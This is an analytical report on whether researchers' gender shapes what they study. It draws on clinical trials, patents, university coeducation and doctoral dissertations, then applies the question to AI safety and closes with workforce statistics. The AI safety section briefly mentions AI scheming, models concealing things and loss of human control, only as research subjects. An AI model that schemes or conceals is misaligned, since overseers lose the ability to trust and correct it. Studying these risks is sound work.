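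Women's share of trial participants was 8.3 percentage points higher when all the principal investigators were women than when none were, before any adjustment. Part of that gap reflects which diseases female investigators study. Among trials of the same disease in the same year, the gap was 4.9 points. The difference between trials with at least one female investigator and those with none was only 1.2 points.

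Gupta illustrates the size of the association with a trial of a heart treatment in which all the investigators were men and 23% of the patients were women. If the association is causal, replacing all the investigators with women would have raised the share of women among the patients to 28%, about the median for trials of heart disease.

Gupta then looked for things that women investigators do differently:

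- They work with more women. Going from no women investigators to all women went with a rise of about 45 points in women's share of the staff listed as contacts at trial sites.
- They run more trials that admit only women, and fewer that admit only men.
- They are less likely to exclude pregnant patients, whom more than half of the trials exclude.

The second of these is a difference in the question as much as in recruitment, since a trial run only in women is designed to find out something about women. The staffing result is more tentative, because the registry deletes the names of site staff once a trial stops recruiting, and Gupta could not check whether trials with more women on the staff enrolled more women as patients. Other studies suggest that they might. In one that Gupta cites, women were much more likely to join a cancer-screening study after a personal invitation from a woman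 than through other channels, although every channel gave the same information.

Gupta also compares the effect of having more women investigators with that of a 2012 law requiring companies to report and analyse results by sex, race and age when they apply for drug approval. Women's share of participants was 0.9 percentage points higher in trials after the law than before it. An increase of one standard deviation (32 points) in women's share of investigators was associated with a rise of about 1.5 points. Gupta says the first number is not a clean causal estimate, and the second isn't either.

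However, a 32-point increase is large. According to *Representation and career trajectories of female principal investigators in clinical trials, 2010–2023*, women's share of sole principal investigators rose from about 30% to more than 40% over those thirteen years. At Gupta's rate, a 10-point rise would add about half a point to women's share of participants.

Trials can also enrol many women when few women lead them. Women In Academia Report's *Research Reveals Major Gender Gap in Heart Disease Trial Leadership* describes a review of 88 trials for structural heart disease, in which 47% of the participants were women. Women held 7% of the seats on the steering committees of such trials, according to Becker's ASC's *The gender gap this specialty hasn't closed*. Serving on a steering committee is not the same as being a principal investigator, though, and the trials might have asked different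 questions if different people had been on the committees.

### Relative and absolute differences

For patents, "35% more likely" and "five percentage points" describe much the same difference, though the first sounds larger. The table gives each result both ways, using unadjusted figures for the two studies of papers and adjusted figures for the other two.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Men | Women | Relative increase |
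|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues | First author | Paper has a sex or gender analysis | 0.17% | 0.32% | about 90% |
| Sugimoto and colleagues | First and last authors | Paper reports sex | 55% | 60% | about 10% |
| Koning and colleagues, 2019 draft | Lone inventor | Patent is female-focused | about 15% | about 20% | about 35% |
| Gupta | All principal investigators | Women's share of participants | about 44% | about 49% | about 11% |

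In Nielsen and colleagues' data, having a woman as first author was associated with about 15 more papers with a sex or gender analysis per 10,000, which is the largest relative difference but the smallest absolute one. About four in five patents by women working alone had no female focus, so a woman's gender is a poor guide to what she will invent.

Small absolute differences can still matter if the work is valuable enough. A field with almost no papers on a problem may benefit a great deal from its first fifteen. But changing only the authors' gender would add few such papers. A rule requiring the analysis could, in principle, cover the other 9,968 papers too.

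### Does gender cause the difference?

Women who care about women's health may be especially likely to go into medical research, or to stay in it. Comparing people who study the same disease doesn't remove this selection, because two cardiologists can have chosen cardiology for different reasons. Employers may also steer women towards women's health, which Koning and colleagues don't rule out. And a company may choose a woman to lead a team because it already plans to make a product for women.

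Rising demand is another possible cause. If patients and companies became more interested in women's health, the new projects might have drawn women in. The 2019 draft tests this with surgical patents. Women's share of lead inventors in surgery hardly changed after the 1970s, so a rise in female-focused surgical patents for a disease probably reflects demand rather than more women inventors. If demand explains the link between women inventors and female-focused drugs, controlling for those patents should weaken the link, but it barely changed. This suggests that demand isn't the whole explanation, though the test only covers demand that affects both surgery and drugs.

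Gupta asks how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain the result away. It would have to be at least as closely related to the investigators' gender as the disease and the year are, and also double the share of the variation that the model explains. A single overlooked detail is unlikely to be that important, but a researcher's prior interest in women's health plausibly could be, and no trial registry records it.

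The software's guesses about gender are a lesser worry. Nielsen and colleagues looked up a sample of authors online and found that 7% of those classed as women were men, and 2% of those classed as men were women. Random errors of that size would make a true gap look about a tenth smaller, so they cannot have created one. Errors and omissions that vary by country are a bigger problem. Sugimoto and colleagues could not assign a gender to about a quarter of authors, and failed more often with names from Asian countries. If the gap between women's and men's topics is larger or smaller in those countries than elsewhere, the overall result is off by an unknown amount.

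All of these studies lack an event that changed the number of women for reasons unrelated to the topics studied. In their 2019 draft, Koning and colleagues considered using the admission of women to all-male universities but advised against it, because the politics that led the universities to admit women probably also drew attention to women's health. Truffa and Wong did use it, arguing that the universities had other reasons for admitting women.

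<!-- Note for the editor: this section leaves out the 2025 JAMA Network Open study. The researcher's request for the journal's page was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to seek the article elsewhere, and the question of whether the supplied copy may be used is still open. -->

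## Do researchers change topics when the people around them change?

After all-male American universities began admitting female undergraduates, the academics already there published more research that mentioned women or compared the sexes. This is the best evidence so far that the people around researchers can affect what they study, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate study of doctoral students, men with more female classmates became slightly less likely to write about women.

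Truffa and Wong's study of universities, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, looks at all-male institutions that began to admit women between 1960 and 1990. It covers the 76, out of 88, that had recently published in the social sciences, the humanities, biology, environmental science or medicine, where researchers could reasonably write about women. They include Yale, Princeton, many Catholic colleges and the military academy at West Point. Women made up 7% of the graduating class in the year before the change, partly because some of these universities already taught women in subjects such as nursing. Three to six years after the change, women made up 28%.

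### Comparing universities that changed at different times

Research about women was growing across American universities in these years, so Truffa and Wong subtracted the growth at universities that had not yet admitted women from the growth at those that had. This is a *difference-in-differences* comparison, the same method Michelman and Msall applied to patents.

In an invented example, University A admits women in 1969, while University B is still all-male in 1973. They publish these numbers of papers about women:

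| | 1968 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| University A | 4 | 8 |
| University B | 5 | 7 |

A's output rises by 4 papers and B's by 2. If A would otherwise have gained 2 papers, as B did, then admitting women added the other 2. In their main results, Truffa and Wong compare percentage growth instead. B grew by 40%. The same growth would have taken A from 4 papers to 5.6, so A's 8 papers are 43% more than expected.

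Both calculations assume that A would have grown like B if it had stayed all-male. That would be wrong if, for example, professors at A were already becoming interested in research on women and persuaded the university to admit women.

There is reasonable evidence against that explanation. Administrators had their own reasons for admitting women. Yale's president told alumni in 1967 that the concern was "what can women do for Yale". New students' school grades had been falling at these universities and rose after women arrived. Neither the number of researchers a university had in 1960 nor the share who were women predicted when it would start admitting women. Research about women was also not growing unusually fast at universities that were about to admit them.

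The women's movement is a harder problem, and it is why Koning and colleagues avoided this natural experiment. It may have changed attitudes on some campuses earlier than on others. In their *Online Appendix for “Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research”*, Truffa and Wong describe searching 30 universities' student newspapers for "women's rights", "civil rights" and "war protest". Mentions did not clearly rise before a university switched, and adjusting for them hardly changed the main result. This makes the movement a less likely explanation for the result, although student newspapers also covered national news and are a poor guide to what professors thought.

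Many of the universities also began admitting women at nearly the same time, 48 of the 76 between 1968 and 1972. By the end of 1975, only nine were still all-male, leaving few to compare the others with. Truffa and Wong therefore repeated the analysis with other comparison groups, separately adding universities that had taught both sexes since before 1940, the three that still admit only men, and a group of women's colleges. The results were similar each time.

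### A 44% increase

Truffa and Wong's main estimate is that three to six years after admitting women, universities were publishing 44% more gender-related papers a year than they otherwise would have. For the average university, that means about six papers instead of four. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 85%. As a check, they shuffled the admission dates among the universities 1,000 times, and only about 2% of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the one they found with the real dates.

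The 44% figure depends on the statistical model, however. In the appendix, a model that measures extra papers instead of percentage growth gives an increase of about 20%, which is not statistically significant. Another model, with fewer controls, gives a significant increase of about 18%. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size.

The result is also fairly sensitive to other trends. Research about women might have grown at different rates at early- and late-switching universities even without the switch. The increase stays statistically significant only if that difference in growth rates changed by less than about 1 percentage point from one year to the next. A larger change is easy to imagine in a period as turbulent as the late 1960s.

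Gender-related papers also rose as a share of all papers, by 0.8 percentage points, but the standard error was just as large, so the true increase could be zero. Truffa and Wong use the 0.8 points to estimate that the growth in women's share of students explains 19% of the rise in gender-related research at American universities from 1960 to 2015, but the 19% could also be zero.

### What the extra papers were about

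Truffa and Wong had over a million papers to classify, so they counted a paper as gender-related if its title or abstract contained a word such as "female", "mother" or "sexual". This broad rule includes a history of family planning among the Virginia gentry, but also a 1966 paper that found a daily cycle of activity in female mosquitoes but not in males. It also includes a paper that found male and female pecan weevils burrow equally deep.

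Three assistants checked 540 of these papers by hand. They judged that 66% were about women, gender or sexuality, and that another 29% were about something else but included both sexes or compared them. The other 5% were mistakes, such as a paper on a marine microorganism whose abstract mentioned sexual reproduction. Such mistakes add noise, but they could create a false increase only if they became more common just when women arrived.

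The 29% matter more for interpreting the result. The number of papers with a keyword in the abstract rose by 43%, but the number with one in the title rose by only about 11%, which could be chance. In the hand-checked sample, 98% of the papers with a keyword in the title were about gender, while most of those that qualified through the abstract only included or compared the sexes. Much of the increase therefore probably came from researchers including women in work on other subjects, as many biologists did between 2009 and 2019. That is a real change, but a smaller one than a 44% increase in research on women's problems.

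Some researchers may have been comparing the sexes all along and only started to mention it in their abstracts. To test this, Truffa and Wong collected the full text of 1,134 articles by academics who began to write gender-related papers after women arrived. Gender-related words appeared in about 40% of these academics' earlier articles and about 58% of their later ones, which suggests that the content changed too. But the test covers only people whose titles or abstracts had changed, so some increase in the text was almost inevitable.

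For medicine, Truffa and Wong also tried the indexing software that Koning and colleagues had used on patents, and again found an increase. Medicine is only one of the fields in the study, and the effect did not differ significantly between fields.

### Who wrote them

The universities did not publish more gender-related papers because they had more researchers or because each researcher published more. Truffa and Wong found no clear sign of either. To see how much of the increase came from hiring women, they divided it into four parts:

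| Source of the increase | Share |
|---|---|
| More women among the researchers | 13% |
| Fewer men among the researchers | −7% |
| More gender-related papers per woman | 21% |
| More gender-related papers per man | 73% |

The first two rows add up to the 6% that Truffa and Wong attribute to the faculty's changed gender mix. Women's share of the faculty rose by about 2 percentage points. Each woman had been writing 0.07 gender-related papers a year, compared with 0.04 for each man. Replacing 2 men in every 100 researchers with women therefore adds 2 × (0.07 − 0.04) = 0.06 papers a year. This is roughly a twentieth of the total increase, which was about 1.1 papers per 100 researchers.

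This number is small mainly because the universities hired so few women, most of them as assistant professors. It does not mean that researchers' gender hardly matters. By the same arithmetic, a 20-point rise in women's share of a faculty would have produced a gain ten times as large.

The other 94% is not all exposure effect either, because a man who arrived after the change may have had different interests from the man he replaced. Among men new to a university, gender-related papers more than doubled compared with the year before women arrived. That year was unusually low, and compared with the four years before it the rise was about a half. The share of researchers with an earlier interest in gender also rose, from about 2% to 7%. (Truffa and Wong counted anyone who had written or cited a gender-related paper, or worked with someone who had written one.)

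To isolate the exposure effect, Truffa and Wong followed academics who had already published at their university before it admitted women. Three to six years after women were admitted, these academics were writing 57% more gender-related papers a year. The increase was 42% for the men, who were the large majority. The estimate for women was higher but unreliable.

In absolute terms, the rate rose from 0.05 papers a year to 0.08, or one additional paper per person every 35 years. Most academics therefore probably did not change topic. A few may have changed a great deal, or a larger number may each have added women to a single study.

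From the 57%, Truffa and Wong calculate that incumbents' change of focus explains at least 51% of the overall increase, or 46% with a more cautious allowance for people who left. The figure is a minimum because they assume that the arrival of women students had no effect on newly hired researchers. But the calculation treats the 57% as exact. At 22%, the lower end of the confidence interval, incumbents would explain only about a fifth of the increase. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, describes the trend as "driven mostly by established male researchers". It would be safer to say that they account for about half of it, with a wide margin of error.

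### Students, subjects and co-authors

Truffa and Wong also looked at why established academics changed focus. One possibility is that they got new ideas from teaching. In course catalogues from 22 universities, the number of classes related to gender rose by about five after women arrived, up from two or three. Truffa and Wong could not match the catalogues to individual professors' research, so the increase shows only that teaching changed too.

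The appendix gives the example of Roy Schafer, a psychologist who worked at Yale's student health centre. Women students challenged him about Freud's view of women, and in 1974, five years after Yale admitted them, he published a severe critique of that view. But feminists were questioning psychoanalysis well beyond Yale by then, so he might have come across their criticisms anyway.

The evidence is stronger for psychology experiments, which often used students as subjects. In 1966, 73% of the articles in one psychology journal relied on college students, mostly men. After women arrived, gender-related papers rose by about half among experimental psychology studies but not among other psychology studies. Medicine and biology, where researchers seldom recruited students, had no such difference between experimental and other papers.

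This suggests that the students themselves mattered, though perhaps not because they gave anyone new ideas. A psychologist who had always recruited subjects from the introductory course would now be testing women as well, and if the abstract mentioned "male and female students", the paper counted as gender-related. Truffa and Wong say they cannot tell whether the women gave psychologists new ideas or just made female subjects easier to recruit. In the second case, admitting women students worked much like an inclusion mandate. Students can also influence research by working as assistants, but Truffa and Wong had no data on that.

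New colleagues are another possible influence. An incumbent's chance of publishing a gender-related paper in a given year rose by 2.1 percentage points, from about 8%. Papers written with a woman at the same university account for 0.9 points of that rise, though this part is not quite statistically significant. Men did not become more likely to write with women, so any change was in the topics of those joint papers. Men who had become interested in gender may also have sought out women who already knew the subject.

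The appendix's example of such a partnership is weak. James Jekel, who worked on public health at Yale, began publishing on teenage pregnancy with Lorraine Klerman in 1970. Klerman had been at Yale since at least 1968 and was already studying the subject, so the admission of women undergraduates did not bring the two together. Their first joint paper came out only a year after those students arrived, and they may well have started work on it before then.

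The effect seems to have been confined to the universities that switched. Truffa and Wong found no clear increase at 50 other universities in the same cities, or at 77 whose researchers often co-wrote papers with researchers at the universities that switched.

### More women in a doctoral class

Few other natural experiments test whether surroundings affect research topics. Truffa and Wong cite studies in which having daughters changed men's political views or their behaviour as managers. They also cite one in which children exposed to inventors in a particular technology became more likely to invent in that area. These studies make an exposure effect more plausible, but they are not about academics choosing what to study.

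Dai and Xia (2023), in *Gender Identity, Peer Effects, and Research Focus*, come much closer. They analysed 771,011 American doctoral dissertations from 1985 to 2015, of which about 9% focused on women by a similar keyword test. The share of women in a department's doctoral class varies from year to year, partly by chance, because neither the department nor the applicants fully control who accepts a place. Dai and Xia used this variation to compare students in the same department who had more or fewer female classmates. The classes were only a few years apart, so slow changes in social attitudes are less of a problem than for the universities that admitted women around 1970.

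When the share of women in a class was 10 percentage points higher, women were 0.61 percentage points more likely to write a dissertation focused on women, and men were 0.32 points less likely. The result for men conflicts with Truffa and Wong's.

In a group of 1,000 students, 400 of them women, these two effects nearly cancel out. The women would write about 2.4 more dissertations focused on women, and the men about 1.9 fewer. Replacing 100 of the men with women would directly add about five such dissertations, because women were more likely to choose these topics. By this rough calculation, the composition effect is about ten times the net exposure effect.

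The study is preliminary, and Dai and Xia define a class by the year its members graduated, so students who dropped out or took longer can alter the mix. But the share of women in a class was unrelated to what its members had published before their doctorates, which suggests that students already interested in research on women had not simply clustered together. Students from classes with more women were also slightly more likely to publish research focused on women in the five years after graduating.

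Dai and Xia think competition may explain the men's behaviour. Doctoral students need a topic of their own and will later apply for many of the same jobs, so a man may leave research on women to classmates who seem better placed to do it. An established professor at Yale in 1970 was not competing with undergraduates for topics or jobs. If this difference explains the disagreement, the effect of new people on a field depends partly on whether its existing members see them as rivals.

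## Should the pattern found in medicine also appear in AI safety?

The pattern should appear only partly in AI safety. In medicine, women are somewhat more likely than men to work on women's health. If that is because some diseases affect women more, AI safety should show a similar pattern for failures that harm some groups more than others, such as AI systems misreading African American English. There is less reason to expect the pattern for loss of human control over AI, which would harm everyone and which nobody has experienced. For that kind of failure, researchers' disciplines and beliefs about the future should matter more than their gender or race.

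Philosophers and social scientists have given several reasons why a field's makeup should matter. Some concern which problems people choose, but others concern only how well a group solves a problem already chosen.

### Noticing a problem and questioning an assumption

Standpoint theorists argue that people's position in society affects what they can easily find out about it, and that people at the bottom often see problems that people at the top miss. The idea goes back to Hegel, who thought the relationship between master and slave was easier to understand from the slave's life than from the master's. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) borrows an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the work of looking after homes, children and the sick, which left men in the ruling groups free for abstract work. The better women did this work, the less men noticed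 it was work, and some theorists attributed the work to women's nature. Someone who starts from these women's lives is more likely to ask why the work falls to them and how the economy depends on it.

Harding also explains why ordinary scientific method can miss such questions. When several teams repeat an experiment, differences in their values tend to produce different results, but values that all the teams share cause no disagreement, so nobody notices them. If ten teams all test a bank's chatbot with questions in standard English, their results will agree closely and all ten will miss the dialect failure.

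This argument applies to the choice of problems, because Harding holds that marginalised lives supply research agendas and "not the solutions". But it works only for problems that some social positions make easier to see. It is a weaker case for changing who does the research, since Harding insists that outsiders can start from other people's lives, as Hegel did without being a slave and Marx did without being a factory worker. Researchers could therefore benefit from listening to people their field does not employ. Harding adds that most scientists belong to dominant groups and benefit from the society they study, which may leave them with little reason to listen.

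Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, also worries about shared assumptions, but her remedy is criticism between researchers. She argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that data are evidence for a hypothesis only given some background assumption. For example, suppose a model answers 95% of a set of banking questions correctly, and the bank concludes that the model will understand 95% of its customers' questions. That conclusion follows only if customers write much as the people who wrote the test do.

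To expose such assumptions, Longino thinks, a research community needs four things:

- recognised places to publish criticism;
- a willingness to change its views in response;
- shared standards for judging which criticism is relevant;
- equality of intellectual authority, so that nobody can use power to shut out a relevant viewpoint. (This doesn't make a novice's opinion equal to an expert's on every question.)

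Longino's conditions are mainly about which claims a field should accept. They affect which problems it studies when criticism turns an assumption into a question, such as when a linguist asks how the model would score on sentences with habitual *be*. But hiring twenty linguists would not help much if the computer scientists never read their papers.

Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's reason for wanting diverse investigators is political, although Longino presents diversity as a way to get better knowledge. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, raises the harder objection that Longino's account seems to require science to cultivate racist and sexist scientists, since their viewpoints differ too. By the same reasoning, AI safety would need to recruit people who would be glad to see machines replace humanity. Hicks answers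 that odious moral views are reason enough to marginalise the people who hold them. If Hicks is right, a field can't decide which viewpoints it needs without making moral judgements.

### Dividing a field's effort

A field may also need variety just to keep everyone from using the same approach. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. If every chemist picks the more promising method, the field fails when that method doesn't work.

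In one version of Kitcher's model, *n* researchers using a method have a chance *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)) of succeeding. Here *p* is the method's chance with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. If there are *N* researchers and the two methods cannot both succeed, the best number to put on the first method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

With 100 researchers, *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1, the field has a 60% chance of success if everyone uses the first method. If about 53 people use the first and 47 use the second, the chance is 89%.

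Researchers with different backgrounds might split up like this because they prefer different methods, but ambition can have the same effect. Kitcher supposes that one of the people using the successful method will win a prize. Once the first method is crowded, a selfish chemist has a better chance of winning with the second. In this example, prize-seekers would settle at 68 and 32, and the field's chance of success would still be about 89%. A field of very similar people can therefore divide its work well if its rewards encourage them to spread out. But *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of Kitcher's model and several others, finds that many of the benefits of dividing the work come from differences among researchers.

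Kitcher's chemists all have the same goal. People choosing whether to study scheming or dialect failures may not, because they may disagree about how to weigh the harms. The 1990 paper leaves the division of effort between fields for later work. In a 2001 book, Kitcher gave up the idea of a single standard of scientific importance, according to Longino's review, *Science and the Common Good*. He instead proposed that scientists should pursue the problems that people would endorse in an ideal conversation "embodying all human points of view" (quoted in Jung, Kaiser and Seide). This proposal applies to the choice of problems, but the conversation is imaginary. In a real one, the people representing each point of view would not have to be researchers.

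### Solving a problem that someone has already chosen

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, give the best-known mathematical argument for diverse teams. They simulate problem-solvers searching for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. A solver with those steps checks the number one place ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher number, and stops when none of the three is higher. The members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, so the team stops only where no member can find a higher number.

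The numbers ran from 0 to 100. With steps of up to 12 places, teams of the ten best solvers reached 92.6 on average, while teams of ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page summarize this as "diversity trumps ability", but the solvers in this simulation differed little in ability. In one run, the best solver averaged 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3.

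Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they say explains the result. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), replies that the theorem is wrong as stated, because it omits the condition that no two solutions have the same value, and that it is trivial once corrected. Thompson gives an example with six solvers, one for each face of a die. If the die is rolled 50 times to pick a team, the team almost certainly includes all six. If it is rolled 10,000 times and only the best 50 solvers are kept, the team consists of 50 copies of the single best one. No employer could hire such a team, and in this model it achieves no more than one copy would. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers with one solver, after assuming that all of them together always succeed and that no single solver always does.

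Thompson reproduced the simulation but credits the result to randomness. Teams that Thompson chose to be as different as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random team. This shows that more diversity on that measure doesn't always help, though differences between solvers may still have contributed to the original result. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a separate replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

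Even if Hong and Page's result were entirely right, we could infer little from it about research agendas. The solvers in their model all search for the highest number, and the model includes no disagreement about what the numbers measure. The nearest case in AI safety is a team that searches one system for failures and agrees on how bad each failure would be. Members with different search habits might then find different failures. But diversity in the model means differences in how people represent and search a problem, which Hong and Page carefully distinguish from differences in gender or ethnicity. They think the two may be linked, and they warn that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust.

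### Harms that everyone shares and harms that fall on some

Harding's argument is the most relevant to which failures a field studies, but it depends on somebody being well placed to notice the problem. The medical and AI cases differ a good deal in how well placed people are to do so.

Women with endometriosis know that something is wrong and can tell a doctor, and a few, like the bioengineer Linda Griffith, can study the disease themselves. The dialect failure also affects some people more than others, but it is harder to recognise. A customer who gets a useless answer can't see that the chatbot would have understood the same question in standard English. The people affected are also a less clearly defined group than women with endometriosis, since many Black Americans do not use habitual *be*. Race should therefore predict who studies dialect failures less well than gender predicts who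 studies endometriosis.

The people harmed by a loss of control over AI would not be a distinct group. A woman has no more first-hand knowledge of it than a man, and someone from Lagos has no more than someone from London. How seriously people take it depends on what they believe about future AI systems, and how they would study it depends on their training. A computer scientist might look for signs of concealment inside a model, for example, while a political scientist might ask who would have the authority to shut the model down.

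Two differences between harms matter here: whether they fall unequally and whether they have happened yet. The table gives an example of each combination and the characteristics that should best predict who studies it.

| | Already happening | Still hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Falls mainly on some groups | A chatbot misreads a dialect: race, region and training in linguistics | A government uses advanced AI to suppress a minority permanently: membership of the minority, and worldview |
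| Falls on everyone | A chatbot invents facts: discipline, if anything | People lose control of AI: discipline and worldview |

Identity could affect what people research through either experience or concern for their own group, and the threat of someone using AI to permanently suppress a minority could help separate the two. Nobody has experienced this threat yet, so if members of the minority study it more than other people do, concern may be enough to influence what people research. The test is imperfect because some of them may have lived through persecution that didn't involve AI.

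These predictions are about researchers who are otherwise similar. A gender gap in work on loss of control would count against the predictions only if it remained among people with the same training and beliefs.

An AI failure that harms everyone may not harm everyone equally. If a malfunctioning AI system cut off a city's electricity for a month, people who relied on medical equipment at home would be in danger first. Researchers' backgrounds could therefore affect which versions of a shared catastrophe they think of. Worldview should matter less as real cases accumulate, because people who disagree about the future can still examine the same incident.

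### Where the idea of catastrophe came from

Some critics argue that a particular worldview has already narrowed what AI safety researchers count as a catastrophe. AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of beliefs. These include transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves), effective altruism, and longtermism, which gives great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their 2024 paper on why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to the eugenics movement.

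Silva and Oduro use this history to explain what safety researchers leave out. In their account, TESCREAL thinkers took over the eugenicists' conception of intelligence and now hope to create a machine with far more of it than people have, which they expect to bring either paradise or extinction. To someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who might ever live, extinction is so much worse than other harms that discrimination against one group can't count as catastrophic. Silva and Oduro reply that what counts as catastrophic depends on who is defining it. Anti-Black racism helped justify slavery and colonialism, which they regard as catastrophic by any reasonable standard.

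One answer is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, and medical researchers rightly still use their methods. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the risk of extinction because of who first worried about it, but it is less effective against a claim about what researchers pay attention to. People can hold a true belief and still overlook other things because of how they came to it.

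That claim still needs evidence about today's researchers, though, not only a history of the ideas. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven sets of beliefs as holding all of them, when effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who believes AI might cause human extinction within 30 years has reason to worry about it, whatever they think of distant generations. If Brennan is right, worldview still affects the research agenda, but mostly by shaping people's forecasts.

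Silva and Oduro's data also complicate their explanation, since only about 1% of the safety papers they counted were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. One might expect a field preoccupied with catastrophe to publish more on these subjects. However, some researchers study other things, such as how models work internally, because they hope to prevent catastrophes that way.

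Another answer to the critics is that extinction would harm every group. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Women and Black people have as much reason as anyone to want to survive, but a field need not put all its effort into the worst problem, because each additional person working on a problem usually helps less than the one before.

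Kitcher's formula can illustrate this if *p*₁ and *p*₂ now stand for how much harm a fully staffed effort on each problem would prevent. If *p*₁ is 1,000 times *p*₂, and there are again 100 researchers with *k* = 0.1, the best division is still about 85 people on the larger problem and 15 on the smaller one. With *k* = 0.05, the benefit of adding each researcher shrinks more slowly, and all 100 should work on the larger problem. The case for concentrating on extinction therefore depends on how much another researcher would add, as well as on how bad extinction would be.

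Companies can also plan for both kinds of harm. Silva and Oduro note that most AI developers' safety frameworks have no trigger for discriminatory harm, but that NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee.

### Does the prediction stereotype researchers?

Predicting that gender or race will affect people's research topics can sound like telling them what to study. Supervisors who already steer Black researchers towards studying models' failures to handle dialects might feel justified, and Black researchers who would rather study scheming might find that colleagues take them less seriously.

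Harding denies that there is a typical woman's life. She points out that feminist researchers have started from the lives of rich and poor women, and of European and African women, whose interests sometimes conflict. Averages are also a bad basis for assigning work. Most American patents by women working alone did not focus on women, so a manager who gave women's health projects to women because of their gender would often ignore what they wanted to invent.

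Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, distinguish demographic diversity from epistemic diversity, which is variety in what people know and how they think. They argue that increasing demographic diversity only sometimes improves epistemic diversity. A laboratory that needs someone who understands African American English should therefore look for that knowledge rather than infer it from an applicant's race.

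This defence against stereotyping weakens the case that composition matters, because if anyone can take up any problem, hiring people with different backgrounds should change the agenda less. Hiring may still change the agenda a good deal if researchers seldom take up problems they have not met in their own lives. Some researchers do take up such problems, perhaps with prompting. Men already working at all-male universities published more research that mentioned women after women students arrived.

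## Who does AI safety research?

AI safety researchers are mostly men, and American authors publish more of the research than authors from any other country. Nobody has taken a census of the field, so more precise figures vary by source. For example, women made up about one in ten respondents to a 2024 survey but three in ten applicants to a leading fellowship in 2026.

### How many people?

AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, according to one count. Roughly 600 did technical research, such as testing models for deception, and 500 worked on policy, forecasting or advocacy. An estimate for 2022 was 300 technical researchers and 100 people in the other roles. Some of the apparent growth probably comes from a wider search in the 2025 count, because more than half of the 500 worked for organisations that already existed in 2022.

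These numbers are rough and rely largely on organisations' websites. The count lists 10 technical staff at a centre at Berkeley, but a member of the centre estimated 18. It lists 25 people at a centre at Cambridge, but one of them thought only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of advanced AI. The count also misses many Chinese groups, as well as academics who study AI safety but don't belong to an organisation known for it.

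The field looks much larger when measured by papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. If 400 people working full time had written them all, each would have written more than twelve a year, so most of the authors must be other people. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* uses a wide definition of safety that includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

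The field's makeup could also change quickly. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete an AI safety fellowship in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 count, though not all of them will stay in the field.

### Gender and race

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report the results of a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by the technology company AE Studio. Men made up 84% of respondents and outnumbered women by about nine to one. These figures are consistent if about 9% were women and the other 7% gave a different answer or none. Most respondents were under 30, about 55% were politically progressive, and only four called themselves conservative. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

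Berg and colleagues recruited almost all their respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. A professor in Beijing who studies alignment but never reads the forum would probably not have heard of the survey. Because the sample was far from random, the error in the share of men could be larger than the margin of about 6 percentage points for a random sample of this size.

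The balance is less lopsided in *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, MATS's analysis of applicants to its AI safety fellowship. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. In the table, "passed" means an applicant met the mentors' standard, which is not quite the same as becoming a fellow.

| Cohort | Applicants of known gender | Women among them | Men who passed | Women who passed |
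|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 845 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 700 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 1,373 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Across the four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed, so the gender imbalance among fellows seems to come mostly from who applies. Similar pass rates do not prove that the selection was fair, since the women who applied may have been better or worse qualified on average than the men.

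MATS knows the gender of only 54% to 62% of each cohort's applicants. If all the cohort 10 applicants of unknown gender were men, women would be 19% of the applicants instead of 31%. That is unlikely, but a modest difference in men's and women's willingness to state their gender could explain some of the gap between MATS and the AE Studio survey. Age explains little of the gap, because the survey's respondents were mostly young too.

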